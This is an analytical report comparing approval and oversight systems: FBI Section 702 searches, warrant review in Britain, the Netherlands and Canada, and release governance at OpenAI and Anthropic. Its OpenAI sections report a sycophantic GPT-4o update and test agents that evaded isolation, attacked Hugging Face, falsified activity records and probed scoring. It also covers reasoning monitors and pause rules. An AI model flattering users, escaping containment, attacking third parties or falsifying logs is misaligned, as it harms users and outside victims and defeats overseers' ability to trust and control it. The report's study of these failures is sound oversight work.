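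But improper searches can't account for most of the fall. About 9 percent of the searches that auditors reviewed in 2021 failed the standard, while the total fell by more than 99 percent between 2021 and 2024. Unless those samples were badly unrepresentative, most of the searches that disappeared would have passed an audit. Many were probably no loss, because the old default had included Section 702 data in searches by agents who never wanted it. Others may have been useful, but the published figures don't show how many.

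One medium-sized field office has required written reasons and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches since June 2023, including searches for foreigners. Its staff told the inspector general that the work was manageable and that agents liked the "top cover". This suggests approval can make agents more confident as well as more cautious, at least where lawyers respond quickly.

The critics in Just Security think a warrant rule would remove agents' fear of punishment, since the worst outcome would be a judge's refusal. It might well, but applying to a court takes more work than filling out an internal form, so agents who already find the form too much trouble could search even less.

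### How the oversight weakened

In 2020, with Attorney General William Barr's authorization, the FBI created an Office of Internal Auditing to check its use of surveillance powers. The office's first audit found that 82 percent of searches met the standard, and its second, covering a later period, found that 96 percent did. Both audits covered searches of data from ordinary FISA orders as well as Section 702. The office also built software that lets FBI lawyers monitor searches in their own field offices almost as they happen.

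The FBI's internal audit office was always understaffed. During the inspector general's review, its unit responsible for national security audits had three permanent employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. The office had found candidates for some of these posts by January 2025, when the new administration froze civilian hiring. In March the FBI told staff that the office would become part of its Inspection Division and lose its assistant director, who resigned in April. An acting section chief took over. The contract that supplied half of the unit's staff was due to end in 2026.

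Under the 2024 law, the Justice Department's duty to audit every FBI search for an American would end on 20 April 2026, or sooner if the Attorney General certified that the FBI had its own process for auditing these searches. The full audit could therefore have passed from the department's lawyers to an FBI office with very few staff, which the lawyers said did not yet have the expertise to do the job alone. The inspector general recommended that the department keep reviewing every search whether or not the law required it, and the FBI said it would continue to cooperate.

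The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published comprehensive studies of Section 702 in 2014 and 2023. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it with one member and no quorum. It still issued a report that September on how intelligence agencies had carried out a 2022 order on privacy safeguards.

These changes left the rules for agents' searches the same but made it less likely that someone would notice if agents stopped following them. That risk is hard to see in compliance figures, because an auditor who looks at fewer searches also finds fewer violations.

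### The lapse of Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 expired at the end of 12 June 2026, the day after the House voted down an extension. According to ASA's *FISA Section 702 Lapses as Congress and White House Clash Over Extension* (2026), Democrats refused to support an extension while Bill Pulte was in line to become acting Director of National Intelligence, and Trump wanted to link any extension to an election bill. These reasons for the lapse had little to do with the FBI's searches.

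Collection continues for now under the FISC's order of March 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the old statute still governs that order, and the court can still oversee it. After the order expires in March 2027, the government will generally need an individual FISC order for each target. In June, two senior Republican senators urged the administration to draft an executive order authorising surveillance, if necessary, to fill the gap.

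One bill before Congress would restore Section 702 unchanged, and another would add a warrant requirement for searches that use Americans' names or other identifiers. Supporters of the programme stress its intelligence value, and the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information (Michigan Public, 2026). That figure covers the whole programme, so it does not measure the value of FBI searches for Americans' information.

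The November midterm elections made the timing of renewal more important because the incoming Democratic majorities are more likely to demand changes. Baratta (2026) reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that Republican Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach renewal to the yearly defence bill before the new Congress meets. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wanted to act before January, warning that a later renewal would produce "a very different 702". On 12 November, the campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations asked congressional leaders to keep renewal out of the defence bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). The coalition also wants to require a warrant or other court order before anyone searches for an American's private messages. In early December, *The restoration of FISA Section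 702 and the warrant dispute* still listed both renewal and the warrant rule as open questions.

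## Independent approval of warrants in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada

In Britain, the Netherlands and Canada, before an intelligence agency uses its most intrusive powers, a minister must agree and an independent reviewer must then approve the minister's decision. A refusal blocks the operation. In 2024 British reviewers refused 0.2 percent of the requests they considered. In 2025 a Dutch board found 4.5 percent of requests unlawful, and Canada's commissioner rejected part of one of 14 authorisations.

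### Britain's double lock

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 brought in the British system, usually called the "double lock". A Secretary of State signs a warrant for phone tapping, hacking or bulk data collection, but the warrant cannot take effect until a judicial commissioner approves it. For police hacking, a chief constable signs instead of a minister. The commissioners are current or former senior judges who work part-time for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO).

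The commissioner checks whether the minister was entitled to find the warrant necessary and proportionate, rather than deciding this afresh, and applies the principles that courts use when reviewing government decisions. Commissioners can question the applicant and consult IPCO's lawyers, its inspectors and a Technology Advisory Panel of outside experts. In an emergency the minister can issue a warrant alone, and a commissioner then has three working days to approve or refuse it.

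A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons. The minister can then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the judge who heads IPCO, to decide the matter. The Act provides no further appeal if the Investigatory Powers Commissioner also refuses or made the original refusal.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) lists 13 refusals. The categories in which a commissioner could refuse total 7,215 requests, so the approval rate was 99.8 percent. Measuring refusals against IPCO's headline total of 363,656 authorisations would understate how often commissioners refuse, because about 95 percent of those authorisations were for communications data, such as who called whom and when, and nearly all of these bypass the double lock.

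Of the 13 refusals, eight concerned hacking (out of 3,036 requests), three concerned keeping material covered by legal privilege (out of 144, or about 2 percent), and one concerned intercepting a target's communications (out of 3,059). In 2019, commissioners also refused several police applications for hacking warrants that each covered a group of targets. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) described refusals in 2023 as few, in line with earlier years.

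Commissioners asked for outside clarification in another 93 cases in 2024. Most of these applications were approved after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the request. For every type of request that commissioners could refuse, the number considered equals approvals plus refusals, so applications withdrawn after a difficult question seem to be missing from the figures. Agencies also sometimes consult IPCO before they apply. In 2024 the intelligence agencies showed it draft applications under a new scheme for large datasets, and IPCO objected to how they had defined some categories. The British approval rate therefore has the same weakness as the US Justice Department's count of final applications.

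IPCO's independence is stronger on dismissal than on funding. Removing a commissioner early normally takes a vote of both Houses of Parliament, but the Home Secretary, who signs MI5's warrants, sets IPCO's budget and cut it by about 4 percent, to £15.31 million, for 2025–26. In October 2024 IPCO went from 15 commissioners working 90 days a year to 13 working 80, and said this would not affect its service. At 2024's volume, each commissioner would have to make about seven decisions each day they worked, even if they did nothing else.

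### The Dutch review board

The Dutch board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), has two members with long experience in the judiciary and a third with technical expertise. It reviews requests from the civilian and military intelligence services after the responsible minister has agreed. TIB applies five tests:

- The service needs to use the power.
- The intrusion is in proportion to the aim.
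- No less intrusive power would do.
- The service will use the power in as targeted a way as possible.
- The request meets the law's formal requirements.

Permission usually lasts three months, and the board reviews each renewal. The board's funding comes from the budget of the prime minister's department rather than from the interior and defence ministers, who sign the requests.

The share of requests found unlawful has recently risen, though we might expect it to fall as the services learn the standard. In 2024 the board found 159 of 4,445 requests unlawful, or 3.6 percent, according to Security Management's *Toename inzet bijzondere bevoegdheden door inlichtingendiensten*. In 2025 it found 206 of 4,615 unlawful, or 4.5 percent.

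The board attributed part of the increase to carelessness. It classed more than a quarter of the civilian service's unlawful requests and about 15 percent of the military service's as avoidable. Typical faults were missing information or an incomplete description of how intrusive a technique would be. Without the avoidable requests, the overall share found unlawful would have been roughly 3.5 percent, though some of the 2024 cases were presumably careless too. The board thought the mistakes resulted partly from policy choices, mainly by the civilian service, to cut back on internal legal checks. The refusal rate can therefore rise because applicants have become less careful, even if the reviewer is no stricter.

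The other refusals involved real disagreement. More than half of the 206 failed at least partly on proportionality. The services often wanted to monitor "non-targets", people or companies that pose no threat themselves but may hold information about someone who does. The board accepts this in some circumstances, but not on the scale the services wanted.

About 70 percent of the unlawful requests later passed in revised form, often because the service had narrowed them. The remaining 60, or 1.3 percent of all requests, either failed again or were never resubmitted, which amounts to roughly one blocked operation a week.

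### Moving control from before to during an operation

The Dutch intelligence services had complained that the 2017 intelligence law hindered their work (TIB, 2025). A Temporary Act took effect in July 2024 for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. For some powers, it replaced the TIB's prior approval with partly binding oversight by a second body, the CTIVD, during and after their use. It also dropped the targeting test for the exploratory stage of tapping internet cables, after which the services explored more data streams.

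The reviewers' figures do not suggest long delays. The board's chair wrote in the 2024 annual report that it had not fallen behind, even though requests had risen by more than 30 percent (TIB (2025)). In 2025 the board dealt with about 96 percent of requests within a week of the minister's signature. Services that can't wait may start with a minister's spoken permission and seek the board's approval afterwards. They used this emergency route for 5.7 percent of requests in 2023 and 2.9 percent in 2025. If the normal route had become too slow, we would expect emergency requests to have become more common.

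This does not fully answer the complaint, because the board's figures start only after the minister has signed. They leave out the time a service spends preparing a request, and any operations it may give up because of the paperwork.

The board received only 70 requests under the Temporary Act in 2025, or 1.5 percent of all the requests it received. This is a poor measure of how useful the services found the law, because some activities it covers no longer need the board's approval. In December 2025 the two ministers sent parliament the services' own first evaluation of the law (*Invoeringstoets Tijdelijke wet*, 2025). The board thought it was too early to judge the law's effects.

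The new law also let ministers appeal to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The defence minister won an appeal in May 2025, when the court found that the board had misunderstood how broadly the minister meant the permission to apply and how the service would reduce the data. The court annulled the refusal and told the board to decide again. A reviewer who depends on the applicant for facts can therefore wrongly refuse a request as well as wrongly approve one.

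The board reported that appeals have made some operations under the Temporary Act slower to review. It used to explain only the specific defect in a request, but now it has to set out every legal element in case the refusal ends up in court. In one case it expected to refuse the renewal of an operation that had been running for years, and worried that the work would stop during an appeal. It suggested that the service also apply under the older law and approved that application immediately, so the operation continued, although the refusal still appears in the statistics.

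The Dutch government plans to replace the 2017 law in 2028, and seems to have decided to combine prior approval and later oversight in one body. Both existing bodies support this, because a single overseer could compare what an intelligence service promised with what it did.

### Canada's Intelligence Commissioner

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired senior judge who works part-time, reviews authorisations for the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which collects foreign communications and protects computer networks, and the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS), which investigates threats to the country. A minister issues most authorisations, though the director of CSIS issues some. According to Lux Ex Umbra's *What the overseer saw* (2026), a post on a blog about Canadian intelligence, the authorisations take effect only if the commissioner approves them, and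 they last up to 12 months. Approvals to keep a foreign dataset can last longer.

These decisions mostly cover programmes or categories of activity, like the FISC's yearly approvals under Section 702. Warrants against individual targets go to the Federal Court. The commissioner sees everything the minister saw except Cabinet secrets, and asks whether the minister's reasons are justified, transparent and intelligible. He can approve all or part of the authorisation, or refuse it.

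The figures below come from the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner's *2025 Annual Report of the Intelligence Commissioner* (2026).

| Year | Decisions | Approved in full | Approved in part | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 13 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 13 | 12 (one with conditions) | 1 | 0 |
| 2025 | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The peak came in 2023, the first full year in office of the current commissioner, Simon Noël. He approved each of that year's three foreign intelligence authorisations only in part, but approved all three of those issued in 2025 in full. We would expect this if the reviewer became stricter and applicants then adapted, but with so few decisions it could also be chance.

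Noël's partial approval in 2025 shows how he applies the test. CSIS can let its staff and informants commit certain classes of otherwise illegal acts, for instance to keep their cover. Noël approved eight existing classes but rejected a new one because the minister had repeated the wording of the law without explaining how some of the acts would respect its limits, such as the ban on causing bodily harm. The minister also had not considered the possible effects on institutions such as universities and the press.

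Noël publishes all his decisions, with secret details removed. In 2025 they included 33 "remarks", in which he raises concerns without affecting approval, and later decisions record how the agencies responded. After remarks from the commissioner, CSE now tells the minister that it "will" pick up information about Canadians by accident, rather than that it "may". Lux Ex Umbra's *Intelligence Commissioner's 2024 annual report* (2025) credits Noël and his predecessor with slowly expanding what the public knows about CSE's work.

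Delay seems less disputed in Canada. The commissioner met every legal deadline in 2025 and issued one urgent decision before he had written his reasons. Wark argues in *The Intelligence Commissioner's lock and key* that the office can stay small because it checks ministers' reasoning and doesn't investigate further.

### Comparing the three systems

| | Britain, 2024 | Netherlands, 2025 | Canada, 2025 |
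|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of 13 to 15 judges | Two legal members and one technical | One retired judge |
| Typical decision | A warrant | Use of one or more powers for three months | A year's programme |
| Decisions | 7,215 | 4,615 | 14 |
| Refused at first, in whole or part | 13 (0.2%) | 206 (4.5%) | 1 (7%) |
| Still blocked after revision | no figure | 60 (1.3%) | no figure |
| Publishes individual decisions | No | No | Yes |

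These percentages are not directly comparable. The Dutch board counts a request as unlawful even if the service fixes it soon afterwards, while British applicants can often revise theirs before a commissioner rules. A long Dutch operation also comes back to the board every three months, whereas a British interception warrant normally lasts six. The Canadian figure depends on how the agencies group their activities into authorisations. If each class of illegal acts had been a separate authorisation, the same decision would have counted as one refusal among 22.

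Differences in counting probably do not explain the whole gap between Britain and the Netherlands. Even after revisions, the Dutch board blocked 1.3 percent of requests, about seven times the share that British commissioners refused at all. The board may be stricter or the Dutch services may file weaker requests, and the published figures fit either explanation.

All three reviewers have the power to block, yet none of the three countries has a low approval rate. Because all three have this power, it can't explain the differences between the countries. It probably matters most because the rest of the review depends on it, since an agency that needs approval again next year has a reason to answer the reviewer's questions. In 2024 Noël let CSIS keep one foreign dataset for one year instead of the five it wanted, because CSIS had not given him information about a breach of the rules. CSIS provided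 the information, and he approved the renewal.

Technical expertise has helped the Dutch board notice missing facts. In 2025 the military service asked to hack a system without describing the specific technical risks. The board already knew of such risks from its other work, and ruled the request unlawful. It also compares the results of cable tapping with what the services predicted. The results have been disappointing so far, and the board takes this into account when the services ask for renewals. Both checks require information from outside the application. But British commissioners also have technical advisers and rarely refuse anything, so expertise alone does not lead to more refusals.

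Canada has the clearest public record of agencies changing their behaviour, and anyone can follow a concern there from one decision to the next. Canada may stand out partly because its changes are better documented, since British and Dutch services could be making similar changes in secret. The evidence comes from only a handful of cases, but it suggests that technical expertise is most useful for finding omissions and that published reasons are most useful for making sure agencies act on criticism.

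### Problems that approval did not reveal

None of the three bodies publishes an estimate of how many warrants it wrongly approves. Several failures became known only through later checks or the agencies' own admissions.

Between 2020 and 2023, CSE shared some information with foreign partners without removing details about Canadians, while the commissioner was approving its yearly authorisations. CSE reported the breach itself and later concluded that staff had not followed its internal policies. In Britain, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) reported that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other devices. Some of the devices may hold data collected under the 2016 Act. IPCO had raised the underlying problems several years earlier.

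Reviewers also need access to the agencies' records. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give IPCO certain documents, the first time a public authority had done so. IPCO challenged the decision and received the documents in September 2024.

More seriously, MI5 gave courts false evidence about a neo-Nazi informant. Judges who approve MI5's warrants also depend on its honesty, though this evidence did not concern a warrant application. After IPCO's investigation, the government planned tighter oversight of MI5, according to the Associated Press article *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

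## OpenAI's safety committees and release decisions

OpenAI puts new models through two internal reviews. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, studies the evidence and recommends what to do, but it can't stop a release. Chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates makes the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt the release.

### From test results to a decision

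OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still in force in September 2026, sets rules for three AI abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before deployment. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it could create a new kind of threat, and it then needs safeguards even during development.

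Staff compile the test results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses a threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the ways the harm could happen, the protections against each one, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or call for stronger safeguards or different conditions. It may consult outside experts but doesn't have to.

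Company leadership appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". A negative recommendation from the group is only advice, unlike an FBI lawyer's refusal to approve a search of Section 702 data, which blocks the search. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which is a modest check because leadership would find it hard to overrule the group without staff knowing.

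Leadership also decides on changes to the framework, after hearing from the advisory group. The framework already allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must keep its protections stronger than the competitor's.

### The board committee since 2024

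OpenAI set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with Altman as one of its four members, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee, without Altman. Together with the full board, it would have the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Company leadership would brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, so it would still get much of its information from the people whose decisions it reviews.

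Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

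OpenAI restructured in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for a set of commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, goes through them one by one. Several bear on release decisions:

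- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but can observe the company's board meetings.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge.
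- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year.

These commitments are probably harder to drop than the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI can rewrite by itself.

The committee is still a form of self-review. In early September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Christiano will only observe the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the requirement for a second nonprofit director who is not on that board. D'Angelo's company is a major OpenAI customer. The nonprofit also owns a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion, so a delay that hurts the company could cost the nonprofit money.

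### What the public can count

OpenAI does not publish how many releases the advisory group or the board committee has reviewed, delayed, changed or refused, so nobody outside the company can calculate an approval rate, which could be misleading anyway.

In a November 2025 Associated Press interview, republished by the Bangladeshi news agency UNB, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever used its power to delay a release. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that "many other times" its questions or requests for data had ended up delaying a model. He also said the company had not pushed back. The following list is drawn from his testimony and OpenAI's own announcements.

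| Date | Documented delay or change | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Withdrawal of an update to the GPT-4o model | OpenAI, after release |
| By May 2026 | Two formal requests to delay a model | Safety and Security Committee |
| By May 2026 | An unknown number of delays caused by questions before the final review | Safety and Security Committee |
| July–August 2026 | Two-week pause in some training, and a longer hold on the largest run | OpenAI (no committee named) |
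| August–September 2026 | Delay to parts of the development and release of Astra, a new model | OpenAI (no committee named) |

Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee does more than sign off on what it receives. The delays caused by its questions resemble what happens when a surveillance court lawyer questions a draft application, and a count of formal refusals would miss them. But we don't know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. We also don't know whether the two formal requests came from ten reviews or a hundred.

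### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was too agreeable. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI described how this had happened.

Before the release, the model had done well on automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for flattery, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good test and trial results. It gave more weight to the results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

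The trial was poorly suited to detecting flattery, because people often like being agreed with and a model that flatters them can score well on user approval. The update had also added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened its protection against flattery. Both the training and the trial therefore rewarded flattery, and the only warning came from people who had talked to the model and formed their own opinion.

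Users complained within days. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about a day.

OpenAI then changed its review rules. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the measurements looked good. It also planned to add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before launch.

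The Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the update. The current version, which OpenAI had published ten days earlier, applies to minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. That version also removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks because persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm. The board committee has a wider remit. Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers "the entire swath of safety and security issues", and Fortune (2025), which carried the interview, gave the example of a chatbot that damages people's mental health. OpenAI has not said publicly whether the committee reviewed this update.

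### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a copy of a model that used software tools to work through a task on its own. The test measured how well models could exploit security flaws, and the agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model, also took part.

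There had been warning signs for weeks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the cybersecurity tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required".

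On 4 July the agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI repaired it, closed the security gaps it knew about and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within days agents had found a new way to communicate and attacked Hugging Face, taking login credentials and some private data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the attack the next day.

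The most important decisions were therefore to let the tests continue in June and to restart them in July. In its published summary, OpenAI does not say who made either decision, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee knew about the earlier signs.

### Whether a release gate covered the test

OpenAI did not plan to release the main model, so an ordinary release gate would not have applied. But the Preparedness Framework also covers some internal use. It applies to agents "deployed only internally" if they represent a substantial increase in capability, and it requires safeguards against a misbehaving model before large-scale internal deployment of any model with High cybersecurity capability.

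The framework does not define large-scale internal deployment, so it is defensible either to count the tests as deployment or not to. OpenAI called the work an evaluation, which suggests that it was not deployment. But the tests launched tens of thousands of agents, and a system running at that scale can do damage even during an evaluation.

Another problem is that capability tests come before the review, and testers deliberately reduce the model's safeguards for them. The riskiest period may therefore come before any committee has a report to read. Stix and colleagues had warned of harm at this stage, though mainly from models with hidden aims. In this case, many agents wrote in their working notes that the attack went beyond their task, but OpenAI was not monitoring those notes during the test.

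OpenAI had monitoring tools that could have helped, but it acknowledged in its August account that it had not run its monitors for agents' written reasoning on these tests or applied the protections used in its public products. It estimated that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, but it suggests that a rule requiring monitoring during tests would have helped more than another review before release.

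OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, is narrower still. It applies to models deployed externally, and to internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

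In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described models going to extreme lengths to obtain the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues partly changed that explanation by finding that many agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. These agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. The attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. Some agents also falsified small parts of their own activity records. The investigators found this in roughly 7 percent of the records they evaluated, so an auditor who relies on such records needs some way to check them.

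The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 complete records of agents' work, far more than they could read, so they relied heavily on AI tools they described as often unreliable.

OpenAI set the dates and questions for the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes this. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of their drafting and editing choices, but they stood by their conclusions.

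The more serious limit was the report's scope, which excluded OpenAI's own investigation process, its planned fixes, and the earlier incidents during training. The report is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but does not explain why people at OpenAI let the tests continue. METR later called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder, a technology news site, lists the access it thinks investigators would need, including the ability to interview staff and run the models themselves.

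### OpenAI's response and the Astra decision

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that "should never have occurred". It stopped using the research model and paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now monitors all training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. It also promised clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

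These changes address the failures in June and July more directly than a new committee would, because an engineer with permission to stop a test can follow thousands of agents in a way that a board committee of part-time directors can't. How well the pause rule works will depend on whether staff follow it when a delay is expensive, and OpenAI has not published figures on whether they do.

OpenAI soon had to decide whether to release Astra, which had not been involved in the attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, states that the company could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concludes that Astra had reached it, the first OpenAI model to get that rating. OpenAI also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release, with the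 most advanced cybersecurity features initially limited to a small group of testers.

OpenAI's evidence included a test based on the Hugging Face incident. When given very hard or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are large improvements, though OpenAI designed the tests and decided what the results meant. Astra by itself still answered about one in twelve of the trick requests, so OpenAI needed other layers of protection.

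The decision also exposed a gap in the framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it had not updated it when it rated Astra Critical. OpenAI has since released Astra. It can argue that it paused the riskier work and specified the safeguards in its August and September announcements. Critics can reply that a company is under more pressure when it chooses safeguards while preparing a release than when it follows a standard it wrote earlier.

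### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state claimed that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate protections (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

Both sides could cite OpenAI's earlier statements. OpenAI has called the incident unprecedented, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to escape an environment that OpenAI had tested. But an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet in May, and OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. The lawsuit could also reveal the facts missing from the METR report, since a court can order a company to hand over documents and its staff to testify. Kolter's account of the committee's delays became public that way.

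### The dispute over OpenAI's arrangements

The best evidence in OpenAI's favour is that its reviews have sometimes slowed it down. The board committee has delayed models, apparently without resistance, and the company held back its largest training run until 28 August 2026. The attorneys general secured a rule that puts the mission ahead of profit in safety decisions. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a technical report and gave outsiders access to internal records. Even Not For Private Gain found it encouraging that the committee had been able to use its powers.

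OpenAI's critics mainly doubt whether the committee has the means to use those powers well. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help the committee oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk case that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The contract that gives the committee its right of approval is not public, so outsiders can't tell which decisions count as matters of safety and security.

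The critics also object to the rules themselves. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged the 2025 version clearly better than its predecessor, but too vague about how certain OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. Not For Private Gain argues that the newer Frontier Governance Framework drops some of the stronger commitments, such as halting development at the Critical level. The difference matters because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it adopts under state law. OpenAI responds that the Frontier Governance Framework covers legal minimums, while the Preparedness Framework continues to govern the most serious risks.

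Staff changes have added to the doubts. OpenAI's head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026, days before the attack. In August the company dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports. Spreading the work across groups might bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, but it might also leave nobody clearly responsible for the evidence both committees depend on.

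Disclosure could settle some of this disagreement. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use its first annual report on the mission, due about a year after the restructuring, to describe when the committee had delayed or halted a release, what staff it has, and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack.

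## Anthropic's release decisions and METR's outside review

At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to release a model. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust chooses some of the directors and has no financial stake in the company. METR, the non-profit whose staff helped investigate OpenAI's agents, has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. It can criticise them in public but cannot stop a release.

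### From risk assessment to release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. In October 2024, Anthropic introduced two internal documents for its decision-makers: a Capability Report on what a model could do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The current policy relies instead on a Risk Report every three to six months. Each covers all the models Anthropic has released, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports.

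The company's specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps in its evidence and reasoning. The draft and the colleagues' comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases and proposes changes to it.

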